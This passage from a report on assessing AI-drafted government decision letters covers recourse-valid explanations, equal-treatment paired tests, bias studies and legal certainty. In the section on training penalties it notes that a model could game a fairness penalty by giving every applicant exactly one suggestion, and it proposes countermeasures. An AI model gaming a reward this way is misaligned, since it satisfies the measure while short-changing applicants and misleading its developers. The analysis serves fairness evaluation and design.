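Criterion 7 comes from an experiment rather than from case law. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) begins with a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has more than $100,000 in net assets and owns a home it could live in. Under the federal rules, either fact alone bars admission. Given the rules and the application, the open model Gemma-4-12B generated an explanation that correctly, and with the right regulation cited, gave the family's excess assets as the reason. If the family reduces its assets below the limit and reapplies, the housing agency will refuse it again because of the home.

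The explanation is true and would pass the first five criteria, but it lacks what Arunkumar V calls recourse validity. An explanation has this property if changing what it cites, without changing what the person asked for, could reverse the refusal.

The formal version treats the rules as a function D that takes a set of facts and returns either "allow" or "deny". Let x be the applicant's facts, and let Δ be the facts that the explanation cites as reasons, leaving out those that define the request. (A student who applies for one kind of grant gets no recourse from being told to apply for another.) Then:

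RV = 1 if some y exists that differs from x only in facts in Δ, with D(y) = allow. Otherwise RV = 0.

In this framework, a reason is a minimal set of facts that is enough to force the refusal while the request stays the same. The set can contain more than one fact. For instance, the US food assistance rules exclude someone who is enrolled at least half-time in higher education and meets no student exemption. Changing either fact removes that reason.

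The central proposition is that an explanation is recourse-valid exactly when it touches every reason:

RV = 1 if and only if Δ ∩ R ≠ ∅ for every reason R

If the explanation cites no facts from one of the reasons for refusal, changing the cited facts leaves that reason intact, and it is enough for another refusal. If the explanation cites at least one fact from every reason, the remaining facts don't contain a complete reason. They cannot force a refusal, so some change to the cited facts must lead to approval.

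The housing application has two reasons, {assets} and {home}, but the model's explanation gives only the first. Naming both would have been enough. A single reason can also be enough if it shares a fact with all the others, because changing that fact removes them all. Anyone who has the rules can therefore work out in advance when a correct explanation will fail.

### What the models did

Arunkumar V turned seven sets of rules into software that could work out every reason for a refusal. Three cover US food assistance, federal student aid and public housing, and four control access to computer systems, such as who may edit a document. In six of the seven sets, 95% to 100% of refusals with several reasons could not be reversed by fixing just one of the problems. The exception was a set modelled on the software platform GitHub, in which the reasons share a fact about the user's role. Every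 possible combination of facts counts equally in these percentages, so they do not show how often real applicants have two problems at once.

Twenty models then explained refusals from a sample of 420 cases, half of them chosen because they had several reasons for refusal. The models answered each request five times, under various instructions, which produced 141,750 scored explanations. The standard instruction asked for two to four sentences for an audit log. Another model listed the facts each explanation cited, and the software calculated whether changing those facts could help. Arunkumar V labelled 200 explanations by hand and agreed with the automatic method on 95% of them.

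One question was whether ordinary checks for correctness could pick out the explanations that gave recourse. The measure is the AUROC, the probability that a check scores a randomly chosen good explanation above a randomly chosen bad one, where 0.5 is chance. For the smaller open models, checking whether an explanation named a rule that had caused the refusal scored 0.93 on cases with one reason and 0.49 on cases with several. The score on cases with several reasons was also 0.49 for all twenty models together. Checking whether an explanation stated at least one reason in full scored 0.48. Of the 17,859 explanations that passed this check, 37% would have left the applicant with another refusal.

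Language models acting as graders had the same problem when Arunkumar V asked them whether the reasons were correct. Three graders gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and their AUROCs were between 0.56 and 0.62. When the question was instead whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts named, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97, Gemma-4-31B 0.92 and Qwen3.8-27B only 0.67. Criterion 7 should therefore require the grader to judge the outcome of a new application, and the authority should first test whether its grader can do so.

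The models' size and capability heavily influenced how often they gave recourse. The table gives the range within each group for refusals with several reasons.

| Models | Standard instruction | Asked to name every rule |
|---|---|---|
| 11 open models, 8 to 21 billion parameters | 23–70% | 55–91% |
| 4 open models, 27 to 32 billion parameters | 44–97% | 84–98% |
| 5 frontier models | 92–99% | 96–99% |

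Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both reached 99% with the standard instruction. Letting models reason before answering also raised the scores of four open models from between 40% and 77% to between 89% and 99%. Refusals with four or more reasons remained difficult. The frontier models averaged 84% on these and the smaller open models 12%. An authority that follows the Dutch government's preference for open models it can run itself will therefore get worse results here unless it picks the model carefully. Gemma-4-31B, which has open weights, reached 97%, but it fell to 58% when given the decision without the rules.

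Adding one sentence to the instructions to ask for every rule improved all fourteen open models that had started below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points. It also made the smaller models' explanations longer, and most of these models cited more facts unrelated to the refusal. Three smaller models were also asked to tell the person exactly what to change, which made almost no difference. These three did best, averaging 95%, when the software gave them the complete list of reasons to put into words. An authority whose benefits software already applies the rules could do the same and use the language model only for the wording.

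Even these figures are optimistic, because recourse validity requires only that some change to the cited facts would lead to approval, not that the explanation identify that change. When required to specify a change, the three models usually proposed a concrete one, but following the proposal exactly led to approval in only 17% to 21% of cases.

### Does the law require every ground?

In general, an authority does not have to give every possible ground for a refusal. Under article 3:46 the reasons have to support the refusal, and one valid ground is enough for that. Neither that article nor article 3:47 requires the authority to look for further grounds once it has found one. Under *Porter*, the reasons need to cover only the main issues. For credit refusals in the United States, Arunkumar V points to Regulation B, which requires a lender to give its main reasons. According to the official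 guidance, a list of more than four is unlikely to be of much use to the person refused.

If, however, the housing agency's software has checked both rules and found that the family fails both, the agency has arguably refused on both grounds. Article 3:47 would then require a Dutch authority to state both. *Chenery* gives US agencies a practical motive to do the same, because they cannot defend a decision in court on a ground they did not state. In the Netherlands, leaving out a known ground also wastes time, since the family could win its objection about the assets, only for the authority to maintain the refusal because of the home.

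A public authority could therefore ask for every known ground as a matter of good service and give criterion 7 a substantial weight. Making the criterion a gate would overstate the law and penalise letters for facts that no letter can change. In the three US benefits systems, between 45% and 86% of the refusals with several reasons rested on facts that an applicant cannot reasonably alter, such as immigration status or a lifetime ban. A letter that states such a ground clearly can satisfy the duty in full. The applicant may be unable to change anything, but can still argue that the authority has the wrong person or has misread the rule.

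Recourse validity also requires rules that determine the outcome. When a municipality judges whether a dormer window suits the street, there is no function D to run, so nobody can compute which changes would have led to approval.

### Reasons without a reasoner

In the experiment, software had already refused the request and the models only had to explain why, so their explanations could be compared with a correct account. No such account exists when a language model also proposes the outcome. Pesch gives the example of a model trained on old building permit files in which the authority refused many applicants from one street. The model may draft a lawful refusal because of the applicant's address, then cite the distance to the neighbouring plot as the reason. Pesch concludes that the reasons stated in a machine-written decision always differ from the reasons why the model produced it.

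The gap is easiest to see when one system decides and another supplies the justification. Pasquale and Malgieri (2024), in *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, imagine software that scores US disability claims by the words in them. "Ambulates" might lower a claimant's score by 50 points, but only by 25 if followed by "with front wheeled walker". With enough such exceptions, nobody could explain a score in ordinary language. An agency might then ask a chatbot to write an opinion in the style of earlier decisions. They argue that the agency must not do this, because due process requires it to identify the grounds for its action in terms people can understand, and the chatbot only imitates such grounds.

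They would accept scoring to speed up urgent claims, outside the ordinary procedure and without written reasons. In one study of about a million US disability applicants, 36% succeeded at first and 59% in the end, so many people waited for money they were owed. The Awb similarly lets an authority omit reasons that nobody needs, and someone who receives the full benefit has little to contest.

In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), Pasquale extends the argument to cases where a human signs the decision. Nevada planned to have a Google system read the transcripts and evidence in unemployment benefit appeals and draft a ruling for a human referee to review. The state hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. Pasquale worries that referees will simply approve plausible drafts, and reports experts' concern that a court could not correct the result because it is not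 allowed to substitute its own judgement for the referee's.

The main legal support for Pasquale's view is *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a bridge to Hindmarsh Island. A statute required a minister to consider representations about land sacred to Aboriginal women, and the minister relied on a summary of them. The judges held that this was not enough. The minister could get help finding out what the representations said, but had to know their content and form a view of them. Pasquale draws a similar lesson from the US requirement that an agency "articulate" a satisfactory explanation, a word that suggests thought as well as text. Neither authority fully supports the argument. *Tickner* concerned a duty the statute gave to the minister personally, and in the Netherlands most letters come from officials who decide on someone else's behalf. Pasquale also accepts automated decisions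 in simple cases with low stakes, such as a fishing licence, if the applicant can appeal to a person.

In *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning*, Cofone argues that AI does not relieve an agency of its duty to defend its reasoning, and sometimes makes that duty harder to fulfil. Cofone's example is the Dutch tax authority, which for most of the 2010s used a self-learning algorithm to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. The algorithm gave higher risk scores to families with characteristics such as dual nationality. Civil servants reviewed the flagged claims but had no information about why the system had flagged them, so they could not have explained the suspicion to a parent who asked. The authority wrongly accused more than 26,000 families.

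Pesch agrees that machine-written reasons do not satisfy the duty if the authority issues the decision without meaningful human involvement. But an official who thoroughly checks the draft can adopt its reasons without changing a word. In that case the model has only sped up the decision, and nobody has to explain how it works, because the recipient and the court can check the text against the file and the law.

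The purposes of the duty support Pesch's position when the rule leaves the official no choice. If the woman's March income was above the limit and the official has checked the figure, she can understand the refusal, contest it and take it to court, whether a person or a model wrote the letter. Knowing how the model arrived at the sentence would not help her. Pasquale and Malgieri's claim that generative AI cannot reliably identify grounds also looks too broad for such cases, given how well the frontier models explained decisions under fixed rules.

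Pesch's answer is weaker when the law leaves the authority a choice. Suppose the municipality may waive the required distance between a building and the neighbouring plot. The model drafts a refusal with three sensible reasons, and the official reads the file, finds the reasons convincing and signs. For an applicant on another street, the model might have drafted an equally convincing waiver, and the same official might have signed that. The official would have signed both letters sincerely, and both would meet the first six criteria, even though the address determined the outcome. Adopting the draft makes its reasons the official's own, but it does not show that the official would have chosen this outcome without the draft.

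The remaining purpose of giving reasons is to make the decision-maker assess the case carefully, which is easy to skip when the draft is already finished. Pasquale and Pesch disagree less here than it first appears, since both object to officials signing a draft without thinking about it. But it is hard to prove that an official did think. Pasquale cites the law professor Adam Samaha, who considered "thoughtfulness audits" of officials but doubted that anyone could define rubber-stamping precisely or verify it at a reasonable cost.

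For criterion 8, an authority therefore has to create evidence while it decides. It could have the official note the intended outcome and the main ground before seeing the model's draft, and keep that note on file. A grader could then compare the note with the letter. This would use up some of the time the model saves, so it makes most sense for refusals that involve discretion or have serious consequences.

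### Proposals to change the Awb

In 2024 the Dutch government asked the public whether the Awb needs additional rules for decisions that authorities make with algorithms. The interior ministry's *Analyse opbrengst internetconsultatie reflectiedocument algoritmische besluitvorming en de Awb* (2025) reports sixteen responses. The law professor Anne Meuwese and colleagues proposed adding a requirement to article 3:46 that authorities using an algorithm explain, in understandable language, which data they used and which decision rules they applied. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom made a similar proposal. The association of Dutch municipalities asked for clear limits instead of open norms, and did not want to leave the matter to authorities and courts.

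The proposed addition would be easier to turn into a rubric than "proper reasons", because it names two things the letter must contain. It best suits software that follows written rules. An authority that drafts a refusal with a language model can list the documents it gave the model, but the model has no decision rules in the same sense. The closest equivalent would be its standing instructions, which do not determine the outcome.

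The government did not adopt the text. In July 2025 it promised to investigate whether to amend the Awb and what information people need to contest a decision effectively. It also raised the possibility of giving part of the explanation in the letter and the rest online. *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2026) reported in June 2026 that this research was still under way, and the ministry promised parliament an update in October 2026. The ministry also discussed a study in which public bodies had admitted that their decisions do not mention whether software selected the case for a check, so a person in the position of the childcare parents would still not learn this from the letter. Some of these bodies were working on it.

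A separate bill to strengthen the Awb's safeguards, the *Wet versterking waarborgfunctie Awb*, would also change the duty to give reasons. The government published a draft for consultation in 2024. The changes do not deal specifically with algorithms, and the ministry has kept its proposals on algorithmic transparency out of the bill. In June 2026 the interior minister, Heerma (2026), told parliament that the government would revise important parts of the bill and introduce it in stages, to take more account of what the organisations applying it can manage. The ministry's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden over stand van zaken wetsvoorstel* (2026) shows that in October members of parliament were still asking when they would receive the decision on the bill's final content. For now, anyone drafting a rubric has to work from articles 3:46 and 3:47 as they stand.

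## Equal treatment

The municipality refused the woman income support because of her March earnings. She may accept every reason in its letter and still object that a neighbour with the same income received support.

### Choosing a comparator

Article 1 of the Dutch Constitution, in the English text from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, requires equal treatment "in equal circumstances". To apply this, a court first needs a comparator, a person or group whose treatment it can compare with the applicant's. It then asks whether the two cases are alike in the respects the law makes relevant. If they are, the authority has to justify treating them differently.

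Most of the argument is usually about whether the cases are alike, since no two neighbours are alike in everything. One may rent and the other own, which matters for a rent subsidy but matters for income support only if the rules count the value of a home. Something outside both files can also justify different treatment. If the income limit changed between the two decisions, the municipality can lawfully grant one application and refuse the other.

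Discrimination law concerns protected characteristics. Article 1 also names religion, race, sex and disability, among other grounds. The EU Charter similarly separates equality before the law (Article 20) from discrimination (Article 21), and EU directives add detailed rules on race and on employment. According to *Impact of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights on Antidiscrimination Law*, the two Charter articles have had a fairly limited effect on cases decided under those directives.

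Discrimination law gives testers a list of attributes to vary, but the general duty does not. *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (Wang, Clark and Peña, 2026) describes a similar distinction in computer science. Group fairness means that outcomes don't differ between groups such as men and women. Individual fairness means that similar individuals get similar treatment, with similarity measured in a way that suits the task. The general duty resembles individual fairness, with the measure of similarity set by the statute. Most published experiments test group fairness.

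### Why scoring each letter misses it

A rubric reward r(x, y) depends on one file x and one letter y. Training raises the average of r over many files, but that average includes no comparison between letters in different files.

Training that compares several answers to the same request hides the gap even further. Suppose letters to Ms Jansen score 0.95 on average and letters to Ms Yilmaz, whose file is otherwise identical, score 0.85. Training compares each letter only with other letters to the same woman, so the 0.10 difference does not affect what the model learns.

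A paired test measures the difference directly. The tester takes n files, copies each one with a single attribute changed, and has the model process both versions:

D = (1/n) × Σ (s(aᵢ) − s(bᵢ))

Here s(aᵢ) and s(bᵢ) are the scores of the answers to the two versions of file i. The formula is based on counterfactual fairness. As Rickman (2025) defines it in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, a model is fair towards a person if changing only their protected attribute would leave the probability of every output the same.

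Copies of a file used to test for equal treatment need to be altered carefully. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of models that rank the urgency of emergency patients, changed gender and first name together, then each separately. The name-only version replaced "Keisha" with "Aaliyah", another name common among Black women, to measure how much the name alone affects the answer. The audit also measured how much answers varied between runs on the same file, since a gap between groups smaller than that variation could be noise.

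### Five pairs of refusals

Suppose a municipality tests its drafting tool on five refusals of income support, each drafted once for an applicant named Jansen and once for an applicant named Yilmaz. The rubric contains the legal requirements and one item for offering help, which a letter meets if it makes at least one concrete suggestion, such as another benefit to apply for. All ten letters score 1.00, and the tester then counts the suggestions in each.

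| Ground for refusal | Rubric score, both letters | Suggestions to Jansen | Suggestions to Yilmaz | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income too high | 1.00 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Savings too high | 1.00 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Missing documents | 1.00 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Partner's income | 1.00 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Full-time student | 1.00 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| **Mean** | 1.00 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

D is 0 for the rubric score but 1.4 for the number of suggestions, which means the Yilmaz letters contain almost 40% fewer suggestions. Five pairs are too few to rule out chance (the standard error is 0.68), but 200 pairs with the same spread would reduce the standard error to 0.11. A court would probably not annul a correct refusal over a missing suggestion, but the municipality would still be unable to justify the difference.

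*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) reports a milder version of this pattern. GPT-4 and a LLaMA model helped with all 30 requests for each of eight identity groups, which differed in age, gender or nationality. However, the warmth of the answers and their use of politeness markers varied between groups, and the two models favoured different groups.

A developer can add the difference to training as a penalty. The model writes both letters in the same training step, and the developer deducts the penalty from the average rubric score R. The penalty can apply to the group average or to each pair:

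Group penalty: J = R − λ × D²

Pair penalty: J = R − λ × (1/n) × Σ dᵢ²

In these formulas, dᵢ is the difference in pair i, and λ sets the weight of the differences. With λ at 0.1, the group penalty lowers the municipality's score from 1.00 to 0.80, and the pair penalty lowers it to 0.62. The group penalty is smaller because the fourth pair, which favours Yilmaz, offsets part of the differences in the other pairs. Better treatment of other Jansens does not make up for worse treatment of Ms Jansen, so the pair penalty fits the general duty more closely. However, it also penalises random variation, so each version needs several letters to average that out.

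The model can easily avoid either penalty by giving everyone exactly one suggestion, because every letter still scores 1.00 and the differences disappear. To prevent this, the developer can also reward additional help, or give both letters in a pair the lower of their two scores, so that the model can raise its score only by improving the worse letter.

### Summaries of care records

Benchmarks for public authorities cover equal treatment unevenly. Amsterdam's benchmark includes social bias among its six dimensions, while *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, leaves social fairness to future work. The most detailed evidence from real administrative text comes from Rickman's study of long-term care in England.

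Rickman started with the records of 3,046 older people who received care from a London local authority, and selected the passages in which social workers described a person's needs. Llama 3 wrote a version of each passage with the gender swapped. Rickman checked that the two versions had the same number of sentences and words, apart from words such as "man" and "woman", and ended up with 617 pairs. Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

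Two of the models, BART and T5, dated from 2019 and served as benchmarks. The other two were the 2024 models Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, and Gemma, with 7 billion. Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender differences in sentiment, themes or individual words. Gemma's differed on all three:

| Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Words about physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
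| Words about mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |

The totals for health differ by only 5% to 8%, but some pairs of summaries differ substantially. In one, a man went to hospital after a fall and was treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman with the same record had "subsequent health complications". In another, the man's summary mentioned a "complex medical history", while the woman's described a 78-year-old living alone in a town house. Rickman searched for invented diagnoses and found only 18 in about 1.6 million checks, so the model was mostly omitting details from the women's summaries.

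Gemma's summaries of women were more positive in tone than its summaries of men. The difference was 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1 by one sentiment measure, and 0.007 by another. Councils allocate care according to need, so a positive summary that omits a chest infection could lead to someone receiving fewer hours of help. A tester who looked only for a harsher tone would have missed such omissions and concluded that the model treated men worse. Rickman did not measure what care managers decided after reading the summaries, and expects an in-person assessment to correct some of the difference, but not all.

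Graders can have the same fault as the models they grade. Rickman tried a third sentiment measure and dropped it because it scored the male and female versions of the original records differently, before any model had summarised them. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that the reward models developers use in training were on average 4% less accurate at matching human preferences for texts in African American Language than for texts in mainstream American English, and often scored the mainstream version higher. An authority should therefore test its grader on paired inputs before using it in training. If the grader already scores one version higher, a penalty based on its scores will train the model to equalise those scores rather than to treat both versions equally.

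### Names

Experiments that vary only a name have mostly found small differences or none. Wang and colleagues had three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters answer emails to academic and public libraries in the United States. The emails asked ordinary questions, such as how to upload a CV or recover a password, and the senders' names signalled one of two sexes and one of six racial or ethnic groups. Each model wrote 2,500 replies in each setting. The researchers then trained classifiers to guess the sender's group from the reply. A classifier can do no better than chance if the replies don't differ between groups.

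None of the 18 tests for race and ethnicity was significant, and the classifier's accuracy was at most about 3 percentage points above the 16.7% expected by chance. For sex, one model, Llama-3.1, gave replies to academic library users that the classifier could sort with 56% accuracy, against 50% by chance. Most of the signal came from the word "Dear", which opened 66.1% of replies to women and 48.4% of replies to men. An earlier experiment, *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025), included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 and could not detect race or ethnicity in their replies either.

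These results compare well with those of human librarians. Wang and colleagues cite a 2006 audit in which librarians gave less complete and less courteous answers to questions signed with African American or Arab-sounding names. But the two kinds of audit measure different things. The classifiers used the 50 most frequent content words, so they would have missed a reply that sent one group to the wrong form but used the usual vocabulary. Wang and colleagues therefore treat their test as a first screen.

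The wider evidence on names is mixed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an audit with 42 prompt templates in which prompts with names associated with Black women received the least advantageous advice. It also cites a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran in hiring, lending and medical triage, where none of 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In the replication, whether the model rated applicants one by one or ranked them against each other mattered about as much as who the applicants were.

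### Ways of writing

People also reveal who they are through how they write. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots, and put each one before the same set of questions. Some questions gave all the facts relevant to a US government benefit and asked whether the user was eligible. The user's sex made no difference to the correct answer, but Llama3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion) were both less likely to tell women and non-binary users than men that they were eligible.

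Kearney and colleagues separate two measures that correspond roughly to the pair and group penalties. Sensitivity is the share of questions on which the answer differs significantly between groups, in either direction. Bias is a consistent tilt across all questions. Sensitivity exceeded 50% for some groups and topics, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. The bias on benefits was much smaller, at most a few hundredths on the log-odds scale, or about one percentage point when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. No one would notice a one-point difference in a single conversation, but across 100,000 borderline enquiries it would mean about 1,000 people wrongly discouraged from applying. Some users may have stated their sex outright, so style may not explain the whole effect.

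Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) found far larger effects from dialect in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*. They paired 350 Wikipedia texts in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, with standard German versions. Ten models read each pair as the work of two writers and matched the writers with options such as a job as a psychiatrist or as a farmworker. A score of 1 meant that every match followed the stereotype, and 0 meant no pattern. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on education, which means it made the stereotypical choice about 95% of the time. Where model size significantly affected how models reacted to dialect text in these decisions, the larger model in the family was always more biased.

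A benefits tool reads one application at a time and does not have to choose between two writers, so these scores probably overstate the bias it would show. The closest evidence from a working service comes from *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025), which tested Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus. The assistant gave lower-quality answers to questions in minoritised English dialects, and typing errors widened the gap. An authority that tests only with names could miss both effects. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) makes the more general point that a result for one cue may not hold for another.

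### Languages

A language model may give a resident who writes in another language the rules of another country. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) put 60 short questions on subjects such as tax, unemployment insurance and complaints procedures to seven models, in English and Mandarin Chinese, under three sets of instructions. None of the questions named a country. The researchers had a bilingual annotator label which country's rules each of the 2,520 answers assumed.

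Without added instructions, the four American models assumed Chinese rules in 42.9% of answers to questions in Chinese and 0.4% of answers to questions in English, a gap of 42.5 percentage points (95% interval 17.1 to 65.0). For the three Chinese models, the gap was 53.9 points (42.2 to 66.1). When told to give a single answer, the models assumed US rules in 74.5% of all answers to questions in English. All seven models showed the same pattern. A municipal chatbot's instructions can name the municipality and the applicable law, which should remove much of the problem. Someone who asks a general chatbot in Chinese about Dutch benefits has no such protection unless they name the country.

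*Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (2026) proposes that answers in Mandarin, Cantonese and English may differ in style, but not unacceptably in the institution's position or commitments. This standard suits government counters. Language can also be a ground of discrimination in law. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *The Court of Justice and Equal Treatment* (2020), the Court held in 2012 that the EU had discriminated by publishing notices of staff competitions only in German, English and French and by requiring candidates to sit tests in one of those languages.

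### When the same answer is wrong

Equal treatment also requires treating unlike cases differently, so a model that ignored everything about the applicant would breach the duty even though it would pass every test described so far. Eurac Research's *The 20th of all EU-r rights* describes a case about parental leave for the parents of twins. The EU directive gave no right to a separate period of leave for each child, but the Court of Justice held that national lawmakers had to ensure that the treatment of these parents took due account of their particular needs.

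A tester therefore needs one set of pairs in which the change is legally irrelevant and should not affect the letter's substance, and another in which the change is relevant and the letter should respond to it.

| Change in the file | What should change in the letter |
|---|---|
| Surname from Jansen to Yilmaz | The name |
| Application in dialect instead of standard Dutch | Possibly the wording, but not the outcome or the help |
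| Applicant now lives with a partner who earns a salary | The assessment of household income, and perhaps the outcome |
| Applicant objected late because she was in hospital | The authority considers whether to excuse the delay |

For the relevant changes, the tester can measure the share of pairs in which the letter changes correctly. A developer who trains the model with a penalty on differences between letters also needs this measure, because the penalty alone pushes the model towards a uniform template.

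Which set an attribute belongs in can depend on the case. Sex is irrelevant to most of a care assessment, but Rickman removed records that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy because swapping the gender would not have given a comparable case. Removing them made the test fair, but the results therefore do not cover the records in which sex matters most.

### Comparators from the archive

The comparators in a paired test are invented, so the test cannot show whether a real applicant, such as a neighbour, got the money. To find out, the authority has to search its archive for applicants who were alike in the relevant respects. The archive records officials' past decisions, which may themselves have been unequal.

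al Khatib, Lokin and colleagues (2024), in *De A is van algoritme*, point out that in the Dutch childcare benefits affair the effects of the selection method stayed hidden partly because the courts judged each parent's case separately. They also explain how learning algorithms for selecting cases get their data: officials have labelled old applications by hand as containing errors or not.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people apply, and 10% of the applications in each group contain an error. If officials check half of the first group and a tenth of the second, they will find about 50 errors in the first group and 10 in the second. If the archive treats unchecked applications as correct, the first group appears five times as likely to make mistakes. A model that looks up similar past cases would then find more refusals for that group, and refusing its members again would be consistent with the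 archive. Deleting nationality from the files may not help, because an address can stand in for it, as in Pesch's example of the street with many refused permits.

Dutch courts do not require an authority to repeat a mistake for the sake of equality, so a neighbour who received income support by mistake is not a valid comparator. The authority therefore has to know whether an old decision was lawful before using it. It could have officials decide a sample of old files again, without names and addresses, and keep only the cases in which they reach the original outcome. This works reasonably well for income limits. But where the law leaves the official a choice, two careful officials may disagree about the same file, so a different outcome does not show that the original decision was wrong.

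## Legal certainty

Before the woman took on extra shifts in March, she may have wanted to know whether they would make her ineligible for income support. Legal certainty concerns whether she could have worked that out in advance, whereas equal treatment lets her compare her refusal with her neighbour's approval afterwards.

### Four parts

*Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues, 2025) divides legal certainty into foreseeability, stability and consistency, which all depend on access to the text of the law. It adds requirements from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional matters, such as publication before a law takes effect and a ban on general retroactivity. A specification can address four parts of legal certainty, each of which depends on the law, on how the authority deploys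 the model, or on the model itself.

| Part | The law | The deployment | The model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessible rules | Published statutes | Published standing instructions | – |
| Foreseeable application | Clear terms | The same instructions for every file | The same outcome however someone words the case |
| Consistency over time | Statutes that last | A fixed model version, with tests before an update | Little variation between runs |
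| No unannounced retroactive change | Transitional provisions | A starting date for new instructions or a new model | Use of the law in force at the relevant time |

Developers can turn only the items in the last column into a training reward. They can train a model to give the same answer when a question is reworded, but they can't use training to publish an authority's instructions or clarify an unclear statute.

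### A rule about driving time

Article 6(1) of EU Regulation 561/2006 limits professional drivers to nine hours of driving a day, which they may extend to ten hours at most twice a week. A tachograph in the vehicle records the driving, and software checks the records against the rule.

The regulation defines a week as the period from 00:00 on Monday to 24:00 on Sunday, and daily driving time as all the driving between the end of one daily rest period and the beginning of the next. One daily driving time can therefore span two calendar days. If it starts on Sunday evening and ends on Monday morning, it can belong to either week, as Guintchev and colleagues point out.

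Suppose a driver drives for ten hours on Tuesday, on Thursday, and again from Sunday evening to Monday morning. In the second week, the driver also drives for ten hours on Wednesday.

| Week to which the programmer assigns the Sunday drive | Extensions in week 1 | Extensions in week 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 3 | 1 | Violation |
| Week 2 | 2 | 2 | Lawful |

Two programmers could thus both follow the text, yet one's software would fine the driver and the other's would not. A programmer could also let the software assign the drive to whichever week favours the driver, but then the driver can't know on Sunday evening whether the drive is lawful without knowing next week's schedule. For example, if the driver also drives for ten hours on the second Friday, the drive is unlawful whichever week it is assigned to.

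Guintchev and colleagues also found a gap involving leap seconds, the small corrections to official time. If a correction removed the last second of a Sunday, 24:00 would not occur that day, and a program that applied the rule literally might extend the week to the following Sunday. No legislator intended this, but Guintchev and colleagues argue that a programmer has no authority to decide what the legislator intended.

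### Natural and formal language

A legislator could avoid some of these problems by writing the rule in a formal language, a mathematical notation in which every expression has exactly one meaning. Jespersen, de Almeida Borges and colleagues (2018), in *When logic lays down the law*, had already used the same regulation to show what such a rewriting might look like. Guintchev and colleagues express article 6(1) in a language called Gallina, as a function of a list w of driving times. In words:

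Every item in a weekly driving period is at most 10, and at most 2 items are greater than 9.

This version is exact, but it does not settle which week the Sunday drive belongs to. That choice falls to whoever writes the separate function that checks whether w is a proper weekly driving period, and Guintchev and colleagues assume this function already exists. Because the rule is an "if" statement, it is also true whenever a list fails the check, so a badly formed record would count as lawful.

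Formal language forces someone to make the choice explicitly, in a text that the legislator can publish. A program called a proof assistant can then check a proof that the enforcement software does exactly what the specification requires, but no proof can establish that the specification is what the legislator meant.

Guintchev and colleagues compare the two kinds of language on five legal principles:

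| Principle | Natural language | Formal language |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | Fits existing law-making, but programmers, sometimes at private firms, choose the interpretation | The legislator can fix one meaning, but current legal institutions are largely unprepared for it |
| Legal certainty | People can read the rule, but its terms allow several readings | The rule has one meaning, but few people can read it |
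| Prohibition of arbitrariness | Programmers resolve ambiguities without giving reasons | The same input always gives the same result |
| Giving reasons | An authority can explain its decision in ordinary words, which may not match what the software did | The specification describes how the software works but does not justify a particular decision |
| Clarity | Citizens can understand the rule but not the program | Most citizens can understand neither the rule nor the data |

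They recommend neither language and consider only conventional software applying rules that leave no discretion. A programmer who assigns the Sunday drive to week 1 does so for every driver, but a language model working from the text of article 6(1) could assign it to week 1 for one driver and week 2 for another.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) proposes combining a language model with a formal model for benefit decisions. The language model extracts the facts from the applicant's file, and the formal model, which has a separate element for each statutory condition, works out eligibility. An applicant could then contest the finding on a specific condition. The language model could still extract a fact differently from one run to the next, but an official can check an income figure more easily than a whole assessment.

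### Asking the same question twenty times

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) measured how often models give different answers to the same legal question. They took 500 US appeals court cases in which one judge had dissented. A model summarised the facts and each side's best arguments, with the names changed. Three models then judged which side should win, 20 times for each case, with their settings as deterministic as possible.

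When each question was asked 20 times, Claude 3.5 named different winners on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who compared contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in how much weight they gave each argument. All three models were inconsistent on only 24 questions, so an authority can't use one model to find the cases on which another will be inconsistent.

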